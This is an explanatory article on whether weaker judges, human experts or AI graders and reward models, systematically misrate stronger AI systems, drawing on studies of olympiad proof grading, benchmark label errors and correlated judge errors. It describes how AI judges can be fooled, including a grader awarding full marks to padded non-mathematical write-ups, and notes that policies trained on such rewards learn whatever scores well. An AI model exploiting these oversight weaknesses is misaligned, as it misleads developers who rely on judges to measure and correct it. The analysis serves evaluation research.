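# Do weaker judges systematically misrate the work of stronger systems?

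## What it means for a weaker judge to misrate a stronger system

In artificial intelligence, a *judge* is any person or model that scores, ranks, accepts or rejects a piece of work. Developers depend on judges to compare models, to choose among several answers to a question, and to supply the signal from which a model learns. The judge used to be the more capable party in most cases, as when a fluent speaker marked a clumsy machine translation. Now people and older models routinely mark work that they could not have produced themselves. All judges make mistakes, and anyone who relies on their scores needs to know whether those mistakes systematically make strong systems look worse or better than they are.

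*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, a 2025 Google paper by Luong, Hwang and colleagues, tested models on 60 proof problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Human experts marked each proof from 0 to 7. On the 30 harder problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 17.6% of the available points, while a version of Gemini Deep Think that had reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad earned 65.7%. The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Pro as an automatic grader of proofs, including Deep Think's.

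The automatic grader did well on average. Across 14 models, its mean grades on the harder problems correlated with the experts' at 0.93, where 1 is a perfect linear match, though it had a reference solution and marking guidelines to work from. It was less reliable on individual proofs. One solution showed that A is at least as large as both B and C, then wrongly concluded that B is at least as large as C. Luong and colleagues report that the grader often misses errors of this kind. Another solution took an approach that the guidelines hadn't anticipated and left a necessary condition out of one lemma. The human grader saw that the fix was immediate and gave it 6 out of 7, but the automatic grader marked the whole solution wrong. The automatic grader therefore erred in both directions, although its scores tended to be too high overall.

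### What judges are for

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of language models as judges, expresses judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ). The judge J takes one or more candidates C and returns a result R, which may be a score for each candidate, a ranking, or a choice of the best.

When developers rank models, they average the judge's verdicts over many tasks, and a misrating judge can put the models in the wrong order or misstate the gaps between them. When developers select among answers, a *generator* (the model that produces the answers) attempts the same question many times and the judge decides which attempts to keep. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, sampled 64 attempts per problem. A mistaken judge discards a good answer or gives the user a bad one.

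Of the uses of a judge, training has the most far-reaching effects. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a reward, and shifts towards outputs that earned more. A model trained this way is called a *policy*. If a program can check the final answer, no judge is needed. But *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct final answer does not certify the argument behind it, and that many proof problems have no final answer to check. For proofs, developers therefore need a judge that reads the attempt. This may be a general-purpose language model with grading instructions, or a *reward model*, which is trained to score outputs, often on records of which outputs people preferred. Because the judge's scores serve as rewards, the policy learns to produce whatever scores well, even where the judge is mistaken.

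### Weaker does not mean unable

A *weaker judge* is one that would do the task less well than the system it judges. Zhou and colleagues measure this directly by having every model, including the judges, attempt each problem 64 times and calculating the share of correct attempts.

"Weaker" and "stronger" have to be defined relative to a task, because the ranking of two systems can change from one task to another. On 400 short-answer problems from Luong and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat OpenAI's o3 by 68.2% to 61.1%, but on the harder proofs o3 scored higher, 20.5% to 17.6%. Rankings can also differ between writing proofs and grading them. When the same researchers asked models to sort 1,000 proofs into four classes of quality without a reference solution, o3 agreed with the human class 54.0% of the time. The gold-medal Deep Think, which had earned more than three times o3's score at writing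 the proofs, agreed 50.2% of the time, though its errors were slightly smaller on average.

A judge that is worse at a task can still be able to judge it. Factorisation is the standard example. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number set as a public challenge. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives its two prime factors, found with Anthropic's model Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the effort at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work of one graphics processor running for thirty years. Checking the result takes one multiplication of two 135-digit numbers, which a laptop does instantly and a schoolchild could do on paper.

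Finding a solution differs from checking one in that it requires search. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) observes that anyone who can check a solution can also find one by proposing candidates and testing each, so the difference is the work of going through the candidates. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes small reward models, built on a language model of about a billion parameters, that learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles (routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start) without learning to produce them. Something similar holds for facts, since picking a name from a list is easier than recalling it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that language models can prefer a stronger model's outputs to their own even when they can't match them.

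How much easier it is to check work than to produce it depends on the task. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei (2025) lists tasks where this advantage disappears. For example, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Checking can also be harder, since fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and a new diet is easy to propose but takes years to test. A long mathematical argument falls in between. The judge must follow every step, because an error in one can invalidate the whole argument.

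An answer key makes work easier to check, as Wei argues for competition problems. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) adds that checking is easy only once somebody has written down what counts as correct. Two studies of olympiad proofs fit this. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found that small open models judging proofs came within about 10 percentage points of the leading models' accuracy, a much smaller gap than their sizes would suggest. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) also gave the judges a reference solution and found almost no gap. Over four runs, the cheaper model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human pass/fail decisions 85.1% of the time, against 85.5% for a single run of Claude Opus 4.7 at about a hundred times the price.

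### Noise, and errors with a direction

A judge can be unreliable without being biased. If it reads the same proof twice and scores it 3 and then 6, the error is noise, and averaging more readings reduces it. Naik and colleagues had each judge evaluate each proof three times and counted how often all three verdicts agreed. The small models scored up to 25 points below the leading ones on this measure, a much larger gap than in accuracy.

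Averaging several readings reduces a judge's random errors but not the errors it makes every time. One judge in the work of Mahdavi and colleagues, the model Nemotron, made both kinds. On 90 proofs with human grades, a single Nemotron reading correlated with the human grades at 0.563, and the mean of five readings at 0.726. But Nemotron also gave 7 out of 7 on all five readings to write-ups that contained no mathematics, only the problem prompt copied repeatedly for tens of thousands of characters, with a rationale describing a complete proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same write-ups 0.

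Systematic error takes several forms. *Underrating* means scoring work below its true quality on average, and *overrating* means scoring it above. *Compression* means giving works of different quality scores that lie too close together. Made-up scores on a ten-point scale show the difference:

| | Poor work | Middling work | Excellent work | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
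| Underrating | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Overrating | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Compression | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Noise, first reading | 3 | 4 | 9 | 5.3 |
| Noise, second reading | 1 | 6 | 7 | 4.7 |

The compressing judge gets the average and the order right but scores the excellent work two points too low. A researcher who looked only at the scores for excellent work would report underrating. Distinguishing compression from underrating requires works from the whole range of quality, which many studies do not have.

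Real judges mix these errors. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) recruited experienced olympiad competitors to mark eleven models' solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad out of 42 points, then asked some of the models to mark the same solutions. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had the lowest human mark of the eleven (0.9), greatly overrated the solutions and compressed the differences between them. The human graders gave the four best models an average of 10.0 and the other seven 1.5, while o3-mini gave them 19.9 and 18.1, reducing the gap from 8.5 points to 1.8. These models are old, but milder versions of the errors persist. Mahdavi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with its successor, gives partial credit to work worth nothing and withholds full marks.

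### Two rates instead of one

Many judges only accept or reject answers. Two rates describe their errors better than a single accuracy figure. The *true positive rate* is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and the *true negative rate* is the share of wrong answers it rejects.

Suppose a judge grades ten answers, six correct and four wrong. It accepts five of the correct answers and three of the wrong ones, so its true positive rate is 5/6, or 83%, and its true negative rate is 1/4, or 25%. It accepts eight answers when only six are correct, so it overrates the system that wrote them. A second judge accepts four of the correct answers and two of the wrong ones, so its rates are 67% and 50%. It accepts the right number of answers, six, but four of its ten verdicts are mistaken.

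That second judge has real counterparts. On the full set of 1,000 proofs that Grayzel used, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed about as many proofs as the human graders had, roughly a third, while disagreeing with them on about one proof in eight. Gemma-4-31B, another cheap model, had a true positive rate of 95% but passed about half of all the proofs. Plain accuracy can mislead even more: in Grayzel's sample of 200, a judge that failed every proof unread would have agreed with the humans 71.5% of the time, because most of the proofs were bad. (Usage varies. Naik and colleagues call it a "false negative" when a judge accepts a flawed proof, which Zhou and colleagues would call a false positive.)

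Neither rate measures compression. If a judge accepts two correct proofs, one ordinary and one brilliant, both rates are perfect, but the judge may be unable to tell which proof is better.

### Knowing the right verdict

All these definitions depend on *ground truth*, the correct verdict established independently of the judge. If an older model gives a newer model's proof 4 out of 7, the score alone doesn't show whether the judge missed the proof's merits or the proof deserves a 4. A second judge is only of limited help, because both judges can miss the same things.

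Questions with known answers provide the cleanest evidence. Zhou and colleagues could compute true positive and true negative rates on more than 4,000 problems because they knew every final answer. But a correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning behind it is sound. Luong and colleagues describe a solution by o3 that was supposed to find every function satisfying certain conditions. It tried only linear functions, found g(x) = 5x, and claimed this was the only solution. The answer is right, but the proof would earn almost no credit. In a study that scores only final answers, a judge who rejected this response for its reasoning would be counted as rejecting correct work.

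Researchers can also plant an error in sound work and see which judges find it. This clearly shows how much bad work judges accept, provided that the planted errors resemble the ones a strong system makes on its own, which is far from guaranteed. Ratings of grant proposals and research papers can be checked against later outcomes, such as whether the project produced anything notable. These outcomes take a long time to appear, and nobody learns what a rejected proposal would have achieved.

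Where none of this exists, careful expert grading has to stand in. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) had 48 specialists spend over 1,000 hours marking models' proofs of 272 university-level problems. By that standard, the judge Llama 4 Maverick was too generous, passing 90.2% of proofs where the experts passed 67.7%. But experts are judges too, and their grades serve as ground truth only while their ability exceeds what the work demands. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of graded proofs, let its graders abstain when a proof lay outside their expertise or was too convoluted to follow. This sensible practice also removes some of the cases that matter most here, although the graders flagged fewer than 3% of proofs as uncertain.

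Studies that only compare reviewers with each other, or AI reviewers with human ones, have no ground truth, so they measure agreement. If an AI reviewer scores a paper higher than the human panel does, either may be misrating it.

### Two popular expectations

A common view is that judges mark down work they do not understand. A judge who cannot follow a step sees a gap, and a careful grader deducts marks for gaps. This view would predict the rejection of the olympiad solution that took an unforeseen route. It would also predict what Zhou and colleagues observed in AI judges, which often solve the problem themselves, get it wrong, and then reject the correct answer because it differs from theirs. If this were the only effect, the best systems would be underrated the most, since they produce the most work that the judge cannot follow.

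The opposite view, that weaker judges overrate stronger systems, is equally plausible. A judge who cannot check an argument has to rely on fluency, confidence, good organisation and apparent expertise. A strong system's work has all of these qualities even when it is wrong. Its errors also tend to occur within a coherent argument, without the self-contradictions that make a weaker system's errors easy to spot.

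A weaker judge may reject correct work because it is unfamiliar, which lowers the true positive rate, or accept incorrect work because it is impressive, which lowers the true negative rate. People often present these as rival predictions, but the same judge can make both errors, as Google's grader did. Whether a system is then underrated or overrated depends partly on how much of its work was correct.

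## What theory predicts about a judge's errors

Suppose a system answers a share *a* of its questions correctly. A judge with true positive rate TPR and true negative rate TNR accepts a share TPR of the correct answers and 1 − TNR of the wrong ones. Adding the two kinds of accepted answer gives the score that the system appears to earn:

measured score = a × TPR + (1 − a) × (1 − TNR)

Epidemiologists have used this relation since the 1970s, because a screening test also misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that judge other models.

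### Two error rates and one score

The table applies the formula to a weak system and to three versions of a strong one.

| | True accuracy | TPR | TNR | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.552 |
| Strong system, same rates | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.784 |
| Strong system, errors hard to spot | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.886 |
| Strong system, correct answers hard to recognise | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.544 |

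The weak system answers 40% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 32% of its wrong ones. Accepted correct answers therefore make up 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 of all its answers, and accepted wrong answers make up 0.60 × 0.32 = 0.192. The judge gives the system a total score of 0.552, about 15 points above its true accuracy of 40%.

If the judge has the same TPR and TNR on the strong system's answers, the true gap of 40 points between the systems is measured as 23. Any imperfect judge with fixed rates produces this compression. The measured score equals (TPR + TNR − 1) × a + (1 − TNR), so the true gap is multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, which is 0.58 here. That multiplier is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

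In the third row, the strong system's mistakes are hard to catch, so its score rises to 0.886 and the gap widens to 33 points. This is closer to the true gap of 40 points even though the judge is worse, because the judge's extra errors all favour the strong system and offset part of the compression. In the last row, the judge recognises only 60% of the strong system's correct answers, so the strong system scores slightly lower than the weak one despite being right twice as often.

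If a judge's TPR and TNR are fixed, it overrates every system below a certain accuracy and underrates every system above it, as Lee and colleagues show. That accuracy is (1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR), which is 0.76 for the judge in the first two rows. A perfect system has no wrong answers for the judge to accept, so its score equals the TPR. A judge can overrate a system that is right 95% of the time by at most five points, but can underrate it by far more.

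*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which a judge reversed the ranking of two models. On biology questions, the small model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. The judge's TPR + TNR − 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Mistral Large is bigger than either model, so this isn't an example of a weaker judge, but the same arithmetic applies to weaker judges.

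Anyone who knows both rates can solve the formula for the true accuracy: a = (measured score + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen. The correction requires rates that hold for the system being judged. When Fiedler used one set of rates for both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, which was further from the truth than the uncorrected estimate.

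### Judges who allow for their own errors

Judges who give marks on a scale can also misrate work by marking it too close to the average. Suppose a grader has read many papers, most of which deserved about 5 out of 10, and now reads one that seems to deserve a 9. The paper may be excellent, or it may be one of the many ordinary papers and the grader has misread it. A grader who knows that their readings are unreliable will therefore give a mark between 5 and 9.

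Let q be the true quality of a work and m the quality that the judge expects before seeing it (the prior mean). The judge's reading equals q plus a random error. Under standard assumptions, the best estimate of q is m + k × (reading − m), where k is the variance of true quality divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. The noisier the reading, the smaller k is. If the judge gives this estimate as its mark, works of quality q receive an average mark of m + k(q − m), because the random errors average to zero.

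Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 2 points. An expert whose readings are typically off by about 1 point has k = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. A weaker judge whose readings are typically off by about 3 points has k = 4/(4 + 9), or roughly 0.3. With m = 5, a work of quality 9 gets an average of 8.2 from the expert and 6.2 from the weaker judge. A work of quality 1 gets 1.8 from the expert and 3.8 from the weaker judge. The weaker judge underrates the best work and overrates the worst without any prejudice.

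Edmund Phelps introduced a model of this kind in 1972 to explain discrimination in hiring. Fang and Moro, in a survey of the later literature, describe the underlying problem as signal extraction. If an employer finds one group's test results less informative, the employer will pull estimates of that group's members further towards the mean. The group's best members then earn less than equally able people from other groups. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) contrasts such accounts with taste-based theories, in which employers care directly about a worker's identity.

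When noise differs between works, a judge can also rank them in the wrong order. *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior* (2023) makes this point about scientific papers. With the numbers above, a paper of quality 9 that reviewers find hard to read (k = 0.3) averages 6.2, while a paper of quality 7 that they read easily (k = 0.8) averages 6.6.

The cautious judge is accurate on average when the works come from the population it assumes. Among all the works it scores 6.2, the average true quality is then 6.2. It errs when a developer uses it to measure a system whose work is mostly excellent, because it scores that unusual sample as if it were a typical one.

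If the judge instead reports the raw reading, works of quality 9 receive an average mark of 9, with individual marks scattered about 3 points either side. Repeated independent readings average out the scatter. But this judge's top marks tend to be too high. Works marked 9 have an average true quality of only about 6.2, because many of them are ordinary works that the judge happened to overrate.

The prediction of underrating also depends on what the judge expects. Suppose the judge knows that a strong system wrote the work and expects an 8. With k = 0.3, a work of quality 9 now gets an average rating of 8.3, so the underrating nearly disappears. A work of quality 4 from the same system averages 6.8, so the system's reputation raises the ratings of its poor work as well as its good work.

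### How many expert labels a weaker judge can save

Developers could tolerate all these errors if a few expert verdicts were enough to measure and remove them. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) calculates how few expert verdicts are enough. In the paper's setting, a developer wants to know a new system's true accuracy. A judge marks any number of answers right or wrong at almost no cost, and experts supply the ground truth for a limited sample.

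The simplest correction averages the judge's verdicts over the large set, then subtracts the judge's average error on the expert-marked sample. This removes the bias, whatever its direction. But the result is only as precise as the estimate of the judge's error, which depends on how many answers the experts have marked. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the system, no method that gives the right answer on average can use the judge to cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

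To see where the limit comes from, suppose the system is right on 90 answers out of 100, and the judge's verdicts are also right 90 times out of 100. The most useful such judge catches all ten wrong answers, and its ten mistakes are all rejections of correct ones. It accepts 80 answers, all of them correct, and rejects 20, so a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong.

The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance that remains. If a yes/no quantity is "yes" a share x of the time, its variance is x(1 − x). Without the judge, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the judge, 80% of the answers have no variance and 20% have 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which averages to 0.05. The judge therefore cuts the number of labels needed from 1,000 to about 556. If both accuracies rise together towards 100%, the saving approaches one half but never reaches it.

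The saving is smaller with other patterns of error. If the judge gets wrong every question that the system gets wrong, and some others, it never catches a mistake, and the saving is at most one ninth. Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible savings for real models, using a multiple-choice knowledge test (MMLU) and a set of chatbot comparisons (MT-Bench). The savings exceeded one half only when leading models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B.

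A judge can agree closely with experts and still misrate systems. One that matches the truth 95% of the time can misstate a system's accuracy by as much as five points in either direction, so it can reverse the ranking of two systems up to ten points apart.

The theorem compares how often the judge's verdicts are right with how often the system's answers are right, so it has little bearing on tasks where checking is much easier than doing. On such tasks, it might not apply to the small models that came close to leading ones at marking proofs. The possible saving can also exceed a factor of two if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the system, but it grows only gradually. It rises to a factor of four when the judge makes half as many mistakes, and to twenty when it makes a tenth as many.

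The proof also covers only unbiased methods that sample answers uniformly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range, which adds a little bias but reduces variance. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when combined with grouping answers by the judge's confidence. These gains are useful but don't remove the need for expert labels.

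### When the answer key is wrong

All these corrections assume that the expert labels are right. If an answer key is wrong on 5% of questions, a perfect system will be marked wrong on those questions and score 95%. A system can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key.

As systems improve, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of questions and a system's wrong answers never match it. A system that is right half the time has 52.5% of its answers marked wrong, and about one in twenty of those is correct. For a system that is right 98% of the time, 6.9% are marked wrong, and about seven in ten of those are correct.

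Benchmark builders can make this worse by keeping only the questions that current models fail. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) tested this practice on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. About 11% of all the labels were wrong, compared with 61% of the labels on images that all 66 classifiers got wrong.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine answers that benchmarks had marked wrong for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* On three benchmarks drawn from existing exercises and exams, the physicists blamed the question, the answer key or the automatic grader in 148 of 152 cases and the model in four. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review. That rise probably exaggerates the effect, because the physicists reviewed only questions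 that this model had failed on every attempt, so removing the faulty ones was bound to raise its score. The evidence from a condensed-matter benchmark is cleaner, because 49 of its 50 questions were kept, many after repair, and the score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, reports a smaller average gain of 7 to 10 points across eight models, and a gain of 30 to 40 points on the faulty questions.

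Errors in an answer key also raise the scores of systems that repeat them. In *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026), one reference answer, a speed taken from a published paper, was physically impossible. The twelve models that found the correct value scored 49.82%, while the two that matched the wrong value scored 100%. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found a reward model that agreed with 78% of the wrong labels the audit detected, compared with 38% for similar models. This suggests that the model had learned the benchmark, including its errors.

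### Errors that judges share

A judge without an answer key often uses its own answer as one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this by scoring models against another model's answers on multiple-choice questions. The judges systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. Such a judge rejects correct answers that differ from its own and accepts any mistake it shares.

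Dorner and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the judge completely reverses the true ranking. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes/no questions right and scores other systems by how often they agree with its answers. System A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and system B gets the same 80 plus 15 more, so their true scores are 85 and 95. Two wrong answers to a yes/no question are always the same, so A agrees with the judge on the 80 and on the 15 that both get wrong, for a score of 95. B agrees on the 80 and on 5 shared errors, for a score of 85. A perfect system would score 80. Real systems rarely get right everything that a weaker judge does, and with more answer options the reversal is usually partial.

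How much a judge overrates a system depends on how similar their mistakes are. On one leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after allowing for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

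Adding judges helps only if their errors differ. Suppose nine judges each accept 30% of a system's wrong answers. If they err independently, a majority accepts a wrong answer about 10% of the time. If they all accept the same 30%, perhaps because they learned the same falsehood as the system, the majority also accepts 30%, and adding more judges with the same errors would not lower that rate.

Most real panels fall between these extremes. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ:

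effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A panel can't be equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation between its members, no matter how many judges it has. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the truth. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not have raised that above about 2.6. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The panel reached 72.0%, and its best member alone reached 71.8%. Across Kohli's datasets, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

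Better judges may share more of their remaining errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared ten judges built on small open models with three leading models from different companies. The average correlation between judges' errors was about 0.2 among the ten and 0.56 among the three, which made the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The three were still far more accurate, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. A panel of eleven that mixed leading and small models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right slightly less often, at 91.5%.

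## Experiments with AI judges on questions with known answers

Whether a judge overrates or underrates strong systems depends on how its true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) change as the systems improve. Zhou and colleagues measured both changes using fifteen language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and fourteen open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Every model served as both a generator and a judge, so the judge was far more capable than the generator in some pairings and far less capable in others.

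The twelve benchmarks supplied 2,347 mathematics problems (from school exercises to olympiad problems), 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and 901 multiple-choice reasoning problems. The judge never saw the known answer. It read the question and one response, wrote out its reasoning, and then gave a verdict of correct or incorrect.

A strong generator fails mostly on hard questions, while a weak one also fails on easy questions. A judge might therefore miss more of the strong generator's mistakes only because they occur on harder questions. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues calculated the TNR only on questions that every generator had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts, and the TPR only on questions that every generator had got right at least once. They drew one response per question from each generator, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results.

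### What changes when the generator is stronger

In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model than itself, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger one. The share of correct answers accepted (the TPR) changed less, and it rose as the generators got stronger. Most judges accepted more than 70% of the correct answers from every generator and nearly all of those from the strongest generators.

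On these questions, the judge's mistakes mostly raise a strong generator's score, so the judge overrates it. The judge is also much less able to tell a strong generator's correct answers from its wrong ones. For Qwen3-32B's answers, TPR + TNR − 1 can't exceed 0.17, even if the judge accepts every correct answer.

Nearly all the judges caught fewer errors as generators improved, in all three subject areas. This happened even when the judge wasn't weaker than the generator. The pattern held when Zhou and colleagues reworded the judging instructions, when they added the much larger model Qwen3-235B, and when they used judges that reason at length before giving a verdict. More capable judges had a smaller advantage over other judges on strong generators' answers than on weak generators' answers. On the reasoning problems, the small model Qwen2.5-7B caught a larger share of the strongest generator's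 errors than GPT-4o did.

A judge that is lenient towards strong systems raises their scores in a ranking, but it does little to improve their output when a developer uses it to select answers. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o filter 64 attempts per problem by Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. Before filtering, the larger model was 10.3 percentage points more accurate. Afterwards the difference was 2.5 points, because the judge removed more of the smaller model's errors.

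Faulty answer keys could explain part of the fall in the TNR. If the key marks a strong generator's correct answer as wrong, a judge that accepts the answer seems to have missed an error. The matching rule doesn't remove these questions, because even the best generator appears to get them wrong. Zhou and colleagues assumed that the benchmarks' answers were correct, so their figures can't be used to estimate the size of this effect.

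### Why judges miss strong systems' errors

Some of the missed errors are certainly real. In one problem, two people each pick a number from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the answer is 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B stated that a 2 and an odd prime give an odd sum, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, rejected the response, and calculated the correct answer of 13/18.

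GPT-4o made a different mistake on the same problem. It missed the case where both people pick 2, reasoned correctly from there, and got 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge, could solve the problem itself, but it accepted this answer and repeated the faulty step in its explanation. Nothing in GPT-4o's otherwise correct solution prompted it to look for the missing case.

Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation by having GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, search 98,782 wrong responses for contradictions, basic errors of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. These surface errors were less frequent in wrong responses from more capable generators.

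Stronger systems' errors are also harder to catch when the judge is a fixed program that good presentation can't influence. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed published data on programming problems, using a basic set of tests as the judge and a larger set as the ground truth. Across 17 models, the share of wrong programs that passed the basic tests rose almost in step with the models' accuracy, from 1.5% for the early chatbot Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is probably because a strong model's faulty program fails only in unusual cases.

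A judge can also be too lenient towards a strong system without becoming worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored answers to mathematics problems from two sizes of Llama 3.1. With the same pass mark for both sizes, 16 of the 19 passed a larger share of the 70-billion-parameter model's wrong answers than of the 8-billion one's. But they tended to give the larger model higher scores whether it was right or wrong. When Iyengar set a separate pass mark for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still passed a larger share of the 70-billion model's wrong answers, about what chance would produce.

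For those reward models, a pass mark suited to the weaker system was too low for the stronger one. It is harder to tell whether the same is true of the judges in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, because those judges gave only yes-or-no verdicts and had no pass mark to adjust. A judge that had become more lenient would also accept more correct answers, but many of these judges already accepted nearly all of them, which left little room for an increase.

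### Why judges reject correct answers

Question difficulty affected the TPR more than the generator's strength did. Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by how often the fifteen models solved a question, and divided the questions into four equal groups. Judges recognised correct answers more reliably as questions got easier. The TNR had no consistent relation to difficulty for most judges, but the two that reasoned at length also caught more errors on easier questions.

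Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare results. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which match, and the bags end up the same if he returns either of those two, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. The small model Qwen2.5-3B gave this answer, but GPT-4o, acting as the judge, rejected it after calculating 1/5. Even a judge far more capable than the model it grades, as GPT-4o is here, can reject correct work when it gets the question wrong itself.

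Zhou and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own attempt at a problem when it wrongly rejected a correct answer. They sampled 5,000 of its verdicts on correct answers at each level of difficulty and had GPT-4.1-mini check for such mistakes. On hard problems, GPT-4.1-mini found a mistake in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections. The other rejections had different causes, or contained mistakes that the smaller model missed.

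On hard reasoning problems, some judges did worse than guessing. Suppose a judge answers a three-option question incorrectly and accepts only responses that match its own answer. It rejects every correct response, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 0. If the wrong responses divide evenly between the two wrong options, it rejects half of them, so its true negative rate (TNR) is 50%. The average of the two rates, called balanced accuracy, is 25%, while a coin toss would score 50%.

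A weaker judge should therefore underrate a strong system on questions that the system can solve and the judge can't. The comparison between generators would mostly miss this effect, because its TPR was calculated only on questions that every generator had solved at least once, including the weakest, which had just 2 billion parameters. This excludes questions that only the strongest systems can solve, so the finding that strong generators' correct answers nearly always pass applies to questions that quite weak models can sometimes solve.

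### Frontier models' olympiad proofs

A proof has no final answer for the judge to compare with its own. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which were open-ended. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then among the leading models, wrote the solutions. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it was false, insufficiently justified or built on an earlier mistake, and marked 42% of the steps wrong.

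Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 judges. The weaker ones rarely rejected any step, correct or incorrect. The rates below are calculated from two averages of the true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) that the researchers published for each judge.

| Judge | Correct steps accepted (TPR) | Wrong steps rejected (TNR) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% |
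| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% |

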